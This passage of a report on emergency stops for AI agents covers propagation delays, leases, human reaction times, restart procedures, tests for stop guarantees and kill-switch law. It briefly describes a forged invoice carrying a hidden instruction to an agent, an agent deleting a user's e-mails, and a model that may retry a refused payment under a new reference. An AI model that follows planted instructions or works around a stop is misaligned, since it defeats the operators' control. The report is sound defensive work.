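| The command reaches every worker | 5 seconds | 10 |
| Actions already in flight finish | | 4 |
| Total | 60 seconds | 124 |

About 41 of the 124 actions are payments. TechTarget recommends that a stop take effect within fractions of a second, and that the system send the command to the agents immediately instead of waiting for them to check for it. This is good advice, since an agent that checks every ten seconds can keep working for up to ten seconds after the command is issued. But even an instant command would prevent only ten actions here, while the employee's 55 seconds account for 110.

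The estimate assumes a constant rate, which is too optimistic for an agent that keeps starting helpers. It also counts actions rather than damage. One deleted customer database can be worse than a hundred wrong ledger entries, so a company should make a separate estimate for each kind of action.

A company can hold an agent's actions briefly before they take effect, so that a stop can still cancel them. If the admission gate holds every payment for 90 seconds, any payment submitted after the fault is still at the gate when the stop arrives a minute later, and it lapses. Suppliers will hardly notice the wait. The method suits payments and e-mails better than database changes, because the agent's next step may need to read the changed data. Slowing the agent down also helps. At one action every two seconds, it takes only 34 actions in the same minute.

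### Why a revoked credential can keep working

The five-second estimate for propagation is far too low if the stop relies only on revoking the agent's credential and the bank continues to accept it. At two actions a second, an agent whose credential stays valid for ten minutes can take up to 1,200 more actions, about 400 of them payments.

One common cause is an access token that the receiving service checks without contacting the issuer. The token is a short digital document, signed by the issuer, that states what its holder may do and when the permission ends. The bank can check the signature and expiry time by itself. This check is fast and works even when the issuer's server is down, but it doesn't show whether the issuer has revoked the token. If tokens last ten minutes, one issued just before the stop works for the full ten. If the stop comes at a random moment, the token has five minutes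 left on average, enough for 600 actions.

Cached permissions cause a similar delay. A service checks with the issuer whether the agent may act, then stores the result to save time on later requests. If the service stores an approval for ten minutes, a revocation during that time has no effect there until the approval expires.

A service can avoid both delays by checking with the issuer before every payment, but payments then fail whenever the issuer is unavailable. The service can still use stored answers for harmless requests, such as reading an invoice. Keeping the bank credential at the admission gate also removes most of the problem, leaving only the risk from copies of the credential held elsewhere.

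### Authority that lapses unless renewed

A lease is a permission that ends after a short time unless a controller renews it. To stop the agent, the controller stops renewing the lease, so no command has to reach the agent. If the lease lasts *L* seconds, the agent can complete at most its action rate × *L* actions after the last renewal. For the invoice workers, that is 60 actions with a 30-second lease and 10 with a five-second lease.

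A heartbeat works similarly. The controller sends a signal at regular intervals, and the gate locks if it misses several in a row. With a signal every five seconds and a limit of three missed signals, the gate locks after about 15 seconds, or 30 actions. TechTarget recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its control system. Otherwise, a network fault could block the stop command and leave a faulty agent running.

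The gate or the outside service, not the harness, has to enforce the time limit. Its clock must agree with the controller's, or a lease may last longer than intended.

The disadvantage of leases and heartbeats is that a network failure can also stop the agent. Suppose the company's network fails eleven times in a month, ten times for 20 seconds and once for five minutes. A 15-second limit would stop the agent unnecessarily all eleven times, and a 60-second limit only once. Each unnecessary stop can leave an invoice half finished, like worker C's. But when the operator does want to stop an agent that no command can reach, the longer limit allows 120 actions instead of 30.

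Short leases also create a lot of traffic in a large system. If 100,000 agents each renew every five seconds, the controller must handle 20,000 renewals a second, and if it fails, all the agents stop. The company should therefore give payments a short lease and low-risk work, such as reading invoices, a longer one.

### How long people take to act

People might not press a stop button even when it is within reach and someone's life is in danger. On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. The moving steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency services after roughly 18 minutes. Perez adds that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved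 on, and that nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee did after more than twenty minutes.

Such cases seem to be unusual. Perez cites a study of camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. In July 2026, the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead pressed the button and that the rider had a hand injury. By then, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. The campaign may have helped, but one rescue is not enough evidence to tell.

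Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Even an employee who knows about the button needs time to respond. *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report by WMSC, which oversees safety on Washington's metro, describes a person with a pushcart who fell backwards on an escalator. The station manager stopped the escalator about 57 seconds after the fall. That is close to the minute used in the invoice estimate, even though a fall is far easier to recognise than a forged invoice.

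Training and a clear rule do not guarantee a quick decision either. If an aircraft's approach is unstable, for example because it is too fast, airlines require the pilots to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, examined why crews often fail to comply. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

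Most unstable approaches probably still end in a safe landing, so pilots may learn from experience that they can ignore the rule. An employee who has seen many odd invoices turn out to be genuine could learn the same lesson. Perez also points out that people grow less attentive when they monitor a process that rarely needs their intervention, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Inattention lengthens the detection time, and deference lengthens the decision time.

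A company can shorten the decision by making part of it in advance. For instance, it could tell staff to press the button after two payments to accounts not on the approved list, without first working out the cause. It should also promise not to blame anyone for a mistaken stop made under that rule. Aircraft now have automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Similarly, a loud alarm in the accounts department could help more than another line on a dashboard.

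### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He took 1,480 incidents from its May 2026 version and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had set beforehand and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

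| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A technical cut-off stopped the system in real time | 32 |
| A company withdrew or suspended the system | 76 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, because the technology or legal authority was missing | 632 |

Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. A stop was available but unused in 340 cases. Some of these may resemble the escalator death, but many may have involved no button and no operator watching, because Perez counts a stop as available if anyone could have pressed a switch or used a legal power.

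The two models agreed in 80% of the incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.32 for feasibility. The 340 cases depend on these feasibility judgements. The models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they agreed and changed five, though he had chosen difficult cases, so the overall error rate should be lower.

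The database also contains only incidents that somebody reported. A quick stop that prevents any harm is less likely to appear in it, so the true share of failures without a stop could be well below 80%. Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop, which also raises the 80% figure. Only 120 of the incidents involved agents as he defines them, which include self-driving cars and robots. Somebody or something stopped 32% of these incidents, compared with 18% of those involving non-agentic systems, but the models classified autonomy less reliably than they classified stops. The study is good evidence that most reported AI harms are not stopped before they are complete, but it gives little indication of how quickly the operator of an invoice agent would react.

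### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The case of the American broker Knight Capital shows how costly a slow response to a fast program can be. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the events in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its share orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which kept an old, unused function. On the morning of 1 August, customer orders activated this function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

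Knight had early signs of the problem, so detection was not the main difficulty. Starting at 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

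The technology team then searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for halting the system and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. If the staff had disconnected it before looking for the cause, the failed repair would have done far less damage.

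Knight agreed to pay $12 million, a small sum compared with its trading loss, to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule on brokers' access to markets. European law now requires kill functionality, but this would not have helped Knight until somebody decided to use it.

### When an automatic stop should act first

Knight was making roughly 1,500 trades a second, so no employee could have pressed a button in time to prevent serious harm. When the damage an agent can do before a person responds exceeds what the company will accept, a protective stop should act first. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations by drifting agents, on average 3.7 steps in advance. For an invoice worker, that is about seven seconds' warning, which is plenty for software but too short for an employee who takes 20 seconds to decide.

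The best triggers detect events that almost never have an innocent explanation. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its system with those entering it. Millions of orders going out after a few hundred came in would have been an unmistakable sign of a fault. The invoice company could block any second payment for the same invoice number. A ceiling on total spending is less precise, since legitimate payments can exceed it at a busy month-end, and a model that looks for unusual behaviour may be even less precise.

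Whether a doubtful trigger is worth having depends on its false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm an automatic stop prevents by not waiting for a person, and *F* the cost of a false stop. Stopping automatically is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose each wrong payment costs €1,000. In the employee's 55 seconds, the workers make about 37 payments, so *H* is €37,000. If a false stop costs €500 in staff time and late payments, the automatic stop saves money if more than 1.3% of its alarms are genuine. With ten false alarms for every real one, about 9% are genuine, well above that threshold.

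But this calculation leaves out how people respond to false alarms. After ten, employees may dismiss the eleventh without looking or ask for the trigger to be switched off. TechTarget also warns that stops can disrupt an agent's legitimate work and advises against halting a whole system for a small problem such as unplanned spending on one service. The answer also changes if the stop itself is dangerous, as with the agent that runs the warehouse's freezers, because *F* may then be larger than *H*.

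The company can make a false alarm less disruptive by having the trigger hold payments at the gate instead of ending the run. An employee then decides whether to release the payments or stop the agent, and money no longer goes out during the 20 seconds this takes. If nobody responds, the payments should stay on hold.

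## Reset, and why clearing a stop must not restart the work

A stop protects the company only while it lasts, and much server software is designed to restart whatever has stopped. Machine builders separate reset from restart, though a software team may treat them as one act. Reset clears the stop condition, and restart is the later, deliberate act that sets the work going again.

### The machine rules and the accidents they prevent

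An emergency stop button latches, so it stays pressed after the operator lets go. Without the latch, the machine could start moving again as soon as the operator let go. ISO (2006) listed mechanical latching and manual reset as significant changes in the second edition of its standard. Under the current edition, the stop lasts until a person intentionally releases the device, and until then no start command may affect the stopped operations.

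The first edition also rules out a device that can latch without sending the stop command. Somebody who saw the pressed button might reach into a machine that was still running. If people have pressed several buttons, ISO forbids a restart until every one has been reset, so one worker can't cancel a stop that another made for a different reason.

Releasing the emergency stop button must not start the machine, because the person at the button may not see everyone in the danger zone. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, releasing the button may only permit a restart, and a separate control must start the machine. The operator must be able to confirm from that control that the danger zone is empty, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is in it. If neither is possible, a warning must give people time to leave before the machine starts.

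A death at a sweet factory shows why this last check matters. BFFF's *Fatal Accident Involving a Depalletiser* (2015), a case study from a food trade body, describes a machine that unloaded pallets of tins and had stopped with an alarm. An employee covering for a colleague's break looked at the control panel, saw nobody inside the machine and restarted it. The colleague had come back and was inside. HSM's *Nestle fined £180,000 after safety failures led to worker’s death* (2010) reports that the accident happened at a Nestlé plant in Halifax in December 2008. The restart was a separate, deliberate act, so requiring one was not enough by itself to save him. The company had a safety key for halting the machine but had not made sure staff knew what it was for.

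HSE's *Animal feed manufacturer fined £500,000 after worker seriously injured*, a page of press releases from Britain's workplace safety regulator, includes a case from March 2023 in which a supervisor restarted a waste-sorting line during cleaning. He had mistaken the worker in the machinery for a colleague in similar clothing nearby. IDEC, a maker of switches, recommends stop buttons that each worker can secure with a personal padlock before entering the machine, so that nobody else can reset them. This protection doesn't depend on anyone else knowing where the worker is.

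ISO warns that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. In HRreview's *Sweet factory fined £300k for machine death*, an inspector points out that pressing a stop button does not isolate a machine. An engineer who wants to repair the invoice company's ledger should therefore wait until the agent has lost its credentials, even if its process has ended.

### Software that starts itself again

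Ordinary software breaks these rules by design, because its developers wanted it to recover from crashes without human help. A supervisor program can't distinguish a worker that crashed from one that an operator killed.

| Mechanism | Ordinary purpose | Effect after an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Restart a crashed program | Replaces the worker that the operator has killed |
| Message queue | Deliver a message again if no worker confirms it | Hands worker C's invoice to another worker |
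| Scheduler | Start jobs at fixed times | Begins the next payment run |
| Client retry | Repeat a request that got no answer | The purchasing agent sends its invoice again |

Kubernetes keeps creating pods, the units in which it runs programs, until a job is complete, so it replaces any pod that is killed. *KEP-2232*, a Kubernetes design proposal, adds a way to suspend a job, which deletes its active pods and blocks new ones until somebody resumes the job. Suspension works much like a latch, but lifting it also starts the job, so an operator can't reset the stop without restarting the work.

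Scheduled jobs can be worse. According to Kubernetes' *cron jobs* documentation, a run that falls due during a suspension counts as missed, and if the job has no starting deadline, lifting the suspension schedules the missed runs immediately. If the invoice company suspends its nightly payment run on Friday and an engineer lifts the suspension on Monday to check the settings, payments may go out before the engineer has checked them. With a starting deadline of one hour, the weekend's runs would be too old to start. Suspension also does not stop jobs that have already begun.

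The EU regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if this creates no hazard. SHP, a health and safety magazine, reports a death in 2012 that shows how restarting can be hazardous. A man apparently fell into the hopper of a baling machine while clearing a blockage, and the machine restarted automatically. The exception could cover an agent that only reads invoices, but not one that pays them. ISO requires a human reset after any emergency stop.

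Events can also trigger a start. At Tata Steel's Port Talbot works in 2019, staff had isolated only part of a conveyor system when a contractor climbed in to fix a leak. According to HSE, his presence triggered sensors in a section that was still live, and a moving beam killed him. Similarly, a webhook can unexpectedly start a new software worker in a part of the system that the stop did not reach.

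### A stop record that survives a crash

A company that tries to switch off every supervisor, queue and scheduler will probably miss one, so it is more reliable to assume that workers will restart and to block their side effects. The fence, the stop record that the admission gate checks first, is the software equivalent of the latch.

The record has to survive a failure of the gate. Safety controllers for machines have a similar feature. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes a function block that can prevent a restart both after somebody releases the emergency stop and after the controller starts up, so the machine doesn't restart when power returns.

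SoundGate, the gate from *Stop Means Stop*, can log each decision on disk before it answers. After a crash, it reads the whole log before it accepts any request. When Khan killed the gate in the middle of a run and restarted it, it still refused actions from cancelled runs and repeats of actions it had already released, and it admitted new work. Reading a log of 1.7 million events took 1.7 seconds, or 3.3 seconds when the log was not already in memory, so recovery hardly prolongs an outage.

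A crash while the gate is writing can damage only the last entry. The gate has not yet sent any answer based on that entry, so it skips the entry with a warning. If an earlier entry is unreadable, the gate refuses to start until an operator has repaired the log, because that entry might record a stop. The log leaves out actions waiting for approval. Losing them is harmless, because a program that resubmits such an action has to wait for approval again. A company should treat a missing log like a damaged one and keep the agent stopped.

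One remaining gap is that the log records what the gate allowed, which may differ from what happened. If a worker receives a release and crashes before contacting the bank, the gate will refuse the repeat as a duplicate, and the supplier will never get paid. Only the bank's records can show whether the payment was made.

The other gap is that a scheduler can get past the fence by starting the same agent under a new run number. SoundGate has no command for lifting a cancellation, so a stopped run stays stopped, but the fence covers only that run. The company therefore needs a second record for the agent as a whole. While this record is in force, the gate should refuse every run of the agent. Reset clears the record. Restart is a separate order that names the new run, and the gate should admit only runs named in such an order.

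### Which frameworks repeat finished work

Resuming a paused run can repeat actions it had already completed. Khan tested this with a step that performed an action and then asked for approval. After the approval arrived, he counted how often the action had taken effect.

| System | Action before the pause took effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and LangGraph.js | Twice | They run the interrupted step again from its beginning |
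| LlamaIndex Workflows | Once | It restores the step's progress from saved data |
| Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK | Once | They save finished results with the data used for resuming |
| Temporal | Once | It returns the recorded result instead of calling the tool again |

CrewAI is missing because it can't save the state of a group of agents that have tools. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns in its documentation that any code before the pause runs again on resume. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer who wanted such code to run only once describes splitting the step in two, with the action in the first and the pause in the second. The developer finds this cumbersome, but Khan's 1,000 random workflows suggest that it works. LangGraph ran the approval step again in all of them, but each action completed in its own step took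 effect only once.

A crash can undo this protection. Khan told LangGraph's developers about a fault in a mode that is supposed to save each step before going on. The program saves a finished step's results and the new checkpoint, a stored copy of the run's state, in no fixed order. After a crash at the same point, one computer repeated the action and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the repeated action on different systems. A company's recovery test may therefore pass on one machine even though the action would repeat on another.

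Temporal handled resuming better than pausing and cancelling. Khan shut down its worker during the approval wait, disabled its cache and made a new worker rebuild the run from the stored history. The action still took effect only once. But an engine can record only results it has received, so if a crash came before the reply to a payment like worker B's, the outcome would still be unknown.

### How worker C could pay twice

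Worker C has paid an invoice, say for €1,000, but the ledger still lists it as open. If the staff skip the clean-up and restart the agent, it may pay the supplier a second €1,000, depending on how the work resumes and on the idempotency key.

| How the work resumes | Second payment at the gate | Second payment at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A paused run repeats the step with the same key | Refused | Never arrives |
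| A new run finds the open invoice and uses the same key | Released | Refused if the bank still has the key |
| A new run pays the invoice under a new key | Released | Paid |

The first row applies to a pause. After an emergency stop, the old run can't continue, so the second row is the usual case. SoundGate treats the same key in two runs as two different actions, so it does not match the new payment to worker C's earlier one. The company then depends on the bank to reject the duplicate. If the bank keeps keys for 24 hours and the agent restarts after a weekend, the second payment goes through.

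The third row could happen if the model chooses its own payment reference. SoundGate's refusals make this a little more likely, because the agent receives them as ordinary results indicating that the action did not happen. A model that gets this result for an invoice the company has already paid may try again with a different reference. The harness should report a duplicate as "already released, check with the bank" and build the key from the invoice number, without input from the model.

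Correcting the ledger before the restart is better than any of these protections, because once the clean-up component has recorded worker C's payment, no worker will find the invoice open.

### What has changed while the agent was stopped

When a stopped agent restarts, its information is out of date, whereas a machine usually restarts with the same metal in the same place. Khan notes that this can happen even during a short approval pause, because the gate holds back actions while other branches keep reading, so the agent may plan with figures that a pending decision is about to change.

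| Information | What may have happened during the stop | Check before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | An exchange rate moved, or a discount for early payment expired | Calculate the amounts again |
| Balances | Payroll took most of the money in the account | Ask the bank for the current balance |
| Permissions | The company removed a fraudulent supplier from its approved list | Read the list again and discard old approvals |
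| The plan | An employee paid the most urgent invoices by hand | Build a new list from the corrected ledger |

The last row is easy to overlook. Manual payments made during an outage can lead to double payments, so staff should enter them in the ledger before the agent resumes work.

The agent's memory may also contain the cause of the emergency. If a forged invoice carried a hidden instruction to pay a certain account first, restoring a checkpoint of the conversation brings that instruction back. Some agents keep notes in files or a database between tasks. Deleting the conversation does not delete these notes, so someone has to review or clear them too.

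Resuming from a checkpoint saves work and keeps the agent's list of what it has done. But it also restores the old plan, the old figures and any text an attacker planted, and in some frameworks it repeats the last step. Starting over avoids most of these problems, but the agent no longer remembers its earlier actions and has to learn about them entirely from the records it reads.

For the invoice workers, a fresh start from a corrected ledger is clearly better. Each invoice takes six seconds, so there is little work to save, and the bank's records are a better guide to past payments than the model's account. The company should keep the checkpoint as evidence. In a longer job, an agent that has converted 400,000 of a million addresses need not begin again if the database records which batches are complete. Ordinary code can read that record, check a sample of the converted addresses and give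 a new run only the remaining batches, without restoring the conversation.

### A restart sequence

No standard prescribes how to restart an agent, so the following sequence adapts the rules for machines. The reset comes between the fourth and fifth steps, once the agent can safely receive a start order.

1. **Find the cause.** ISO's current edition, as IDEC quotes it, requires a machine's instructions to tell users to look for the reason for a stop before they release the button. At the invoice company, somebody should compare the wrong payments with the invoices, the model's proposals and the gate's log. If the cause stays unknown, the agent should return only with a person approving each payment.
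2. **Settle unknown outcomes.** The clean-up component asks the bank about worker B's payment and any release without a recorded result. An invoice that is still unresolved stays out of the new run.
3. **Empty the queues.** Staff go through waiting messages and missed jobs and delete or approve them, so that a backlog doesn't start all at once.
4. **Issue new, limited credentials.** The old ones stay revoked in case a copy survives somewhere. The new bank credential could allow payments of up to €100 to approved suppliers.
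5. **Restart in stages.** One worker starts, and the other three follow if its results are correct.
6. **Keep the stop ready.** Before the first real payment, the operator presses the button during a test run and checks that the gate refuses the next action. The new run must be within the button's scope.

A longer first stage can reveal rarer faults. If a fault affects one invoice in 50, the chance that 20 invoices all come out right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The company would need to check 149 invoices for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. One worker handles that many in about 15 minutes, though a person takes much longer to check them.

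The EU regulation allows a remote supervisor to start an autonomous mobile machine only when the supervisor can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Similarly, an agent's operator needs a live list of the agent's actions and a working gate before ordering it to start.

#### Who may give the order

Anyone in the accounts department may stop the agent, but far fewer people should be able to restart it, since a wrong restart does more harm than a short delay. The law gives little guidance on restarting, so the company has to name these people itself. A sensible rule is to require both an engineer, who confirms that the cause is gone or contained, and the head of accounts, who confirms that the ledger is correct and accepts the remaining risk. Neither the agent nor its harness should hold a credential that can reset the stop.

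As with the padlocks, each person investigating the incident could also place a personal hold on the agent that only they can remove. This would prevent the agent from starting up while an engineer is still repairing the ledger. The company needs a procedure for holds whose owner has gone home, which should begin with a phone call to the owner.

### How long to wait

The employee who restarted the machine at the sweet factory was there to keep production running. Accounts staff with thousands of unpaid invoices will feel similar pressure to restart, and a rough calculation can help them resist it.

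Suppose an hour's delay costs 50 cents per invoice. At forty invoices a minute, another hour of investigation delays 2,400 invoices and costs €1,200. If the fault returns, about 41 wrong payments of €1,000 may go out before the employee stops the agent again, a loss of €41,000. The extra hour is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a recurrence by more than 1,200/41,000, or about three percentage points. Investigation will often achieve that in the first hour but may no longer do so in the tenth.

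Restarting with one worker barely changes this threshold, because it cuts both the benefit and the possible loss to about a quarter. Limiting the size of each payment changes it a great deal. One worker handles 600 invoices an hour, and keeping it idle for that hour costs €300. If each payment is limited to €100, a minute of wrong payments costs at most about €1,000. Waiting another hour would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by at least 30 percentage points. If there are enough small invoices, the company can resume them early, once it has settled the unknown outcomes. It can keep looking for the cause while the large invoices wait.

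This reasoning applies only when the company can limit the loss. An agent that deletes records has no equivalent of a €100 ceiling unless somebody can restore what it deletes, so it should stay stopped for longer. The company should decide in advance how long each kind of work can wait and who will do the urgent part by hand. Once somebody has paid the wages and the electricity bill, there is much less reason to hurry the restart.

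## What an adequate stop guarantees, and how to test it

The operator presses the stop button in a test run before the invoice agent returns to work. To tell whether the stop has passed, the company needs a written guarantee that the test could disprove. No standard defines such a guarantee for software agents, so the following specification combines machine safety rules with the measures available in software.

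| Clause | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One authenticated human action starts the stop, at any time and in every operating mode | The operator is already logged in, and the order can reach the gate |
| Halt | Within a stated time, the gate stops admitting side effects from anything in the stated scope | Every side effect has to pass through the gate, and the record of descent is complete |
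| Report | The operator receives a list of all actions, each marked as done, not done or unknown | The gate logs every release, and outside services answer status queries |
| Hold | The stop stays in force through a crash, a restart or a restored backup | The gate saves the stop to disk before confirming it, and refuses everything if it can't read its records |
| Restart | Nothing in the scope resumes until an authorised person gives a separate, deliberate order | The stop record covers the whole agent, and no credential of the agent can clear it |

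For the invoice company, one second is a reasonable deadline for the halt clause, because the order only has to reach the gate. In that time, the gate could release about two more actions from the four workers. If the designer allows a grace period, the actions listed for it may continue until it ends. The clean-up component works under its own identifier and is outside the scope.

The halt clause covers what the gate admits, so worker B's payment, which had already left, may still take effect without violating the clause. *Stop Means Stop* has a stricter version, under which no further action of the run may take effect once the caller has seen the stop. A gate could meet that clause by delaying its confirmation until every released action had received a reply. But if the bank never replied, the operator would never get a confirmation.

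### A pass-or-fail test for each clause

Khan's tests of agent frameworks are a good example to follow because each one had a yes-or-no result. The company can get equally clear results with a simulated bank that keeps its own record of payments. For these tests, the company should replace the model with a script that ignores every request to stop and keeps submitting payments. A cooperative model might stop when asked, which would hide a broken gate.

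To test the start clause, the person on duty presses the button once from their usual place of work. The test covers the overnight run, the test mode and the mode without approvals. The stop fails if it requires another login or a second confirmation in any of these cases. It also fails if the gate accepts an unsigned order or an old order that somebody has recorded and sent again.

To test the halt clause, the script submits payments continuously while a helper, a scheduled job and a queued message wait to act. The stop fails if the gate releases a single action from any of them after the deadline. Testers should repeat this ten times and record the slowest result, as machine builders do with stopping times. Testers must also check that the gate released legitimate payments before the stop, because a gate that refused everything would pass this test.

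The report clause needs a test bank that pays some requests and replies, pays others without replying, and loses the rest. The report fails if it omits an action, lists a paid invoice as "not done" or lists an unpaid one as "done". It also fails if it marks an action "unknown" when the gate never released it or the bank has already replied about it. Otherwise, a report could pass by marking every action "unknown".

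To test the hold clause, a tester kills the gate just after it confirms the stop, restarts it, and lets the script submit payments under old and new run numbers. The tester then restores the gate from the previous day's backup, which has no record of the stop, so a gate that relied on it would let the payments through. The company can prevent this by storing stop records in a second place or by making every restored gate start in the stopped condition.

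The restart clause takes the longest to test. The tester leaves supervisors, queues and schedulers running for at least one full cycle, which is a day if the agent has a nightly payment run. The tester then clears the stop and waits through another cycle. The stop fails the test if any side effect occurs before the separate start order.

### What no stop can promise

No stop can reverse a payment that the bank has committed, or determine whether a payment went through without an answer from the bank. A stop at the gate does not affect actions that bypass the gate, or a copy of the agent running on someone else's computer with a credential the company has forgotten. It takes effect only after a person presses the button or an automatic rule detects the problem.

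*Stop Means Stop* also excludes the quality and timing of human decisions from its contract. A gate can block a rejected payment, but it can't ensure that a tired employee rejects the right one. Every clause in the contract rules something out, and none requires anyone to eventually decide on a held action, so a gate could satisfy the whole contract while suppliers waited forever. The five clauses above have the same gap, which the company should fill with a separate target, such as a decision on every held payment within one working day.

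### What official texts ask for

#### The Singapore principle

Some official guidance overstates what a stop can do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The eighth of the companion report's ten principles is interruptibility, which means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so.

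The companion report makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary. This works for files on the company's own servers but less well for payments, because their effects are in the bank's records, which the company does not control. The report also acknowledges that some actions may be irreversible. For example, nobody can reverse an e-mail that a supplier has already read.

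The rest of the principle agrees well with the specification. Developers should build the stop outside the agent's reasoning loop and offer several levels of intervention, from slowing the agent to ending it. Deployers should decide when to use each. Bengio and colleagues also cite advice from Singapore's media and technology regulator about OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's e-mails. The regulator recommends running the kill switch on a separate control system that the agent can't alter. With that arrangement, Yue would not have had to run to her computer.

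The companion report leaves the retirement of agents to future research, including how to revoke credentials, end sub-agents and background tasks, and preserve evidence. An emergency stop has to handle these same tasks in seconds.

#### European law

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build in this control and explain it in the instructions for use. Perez points out that no public authority may press the button.

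The Act, as adopted in 2024, would apply Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 at the latest for systems built into regulated products. Providers should check the Act's consolidated text for the date in force. An agent that pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list covers uses such as recruitment, the credit scoring of individuals and critical infrastructure.

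The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Its rules on latching and restarting are the most exact of the texts compared here, but they cover software only if it is part of a machine or performs a safety function for one. They would apply to an agent that drives a forklift truck, for example, but not to one that only makes payments.

#### Proposals in the United States

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a stop. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, four months after its introduction. Ted Lieu, its Democratic sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

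The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to keep the ability to stop these systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Perez adds that a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating data.

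These thresholds would exclude the invoice company but could include its model provider, whose emergency stop would not halt the agent's scheduled jobs. The bill might also not have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the bill exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, and the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model.

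*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists two further bills from other members of Congress in September: the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US standards agency write guidelines for controlling agents, and the AI Emergency Button Act, which Representative Tom Kean introduced. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that same month that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on any of the AI bills before it.

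California is at an earlier stage. In a September order, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider a shut-off but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The recommendations, released on 18 November, say that companies should develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They have no legal force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

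| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Clauses it comes closest to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | EU law for high-risk systems | Start |
| Machinery Regulation | EU law for machinery, applying from January 2027 | Start, hold and restart |
| Singapore principle | Voluntary guidance | Start and halt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Halt, on a federal order |
| California's recommendations | Proposals to the legislature | Halt, on a state order |

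#### Forty instruments compared

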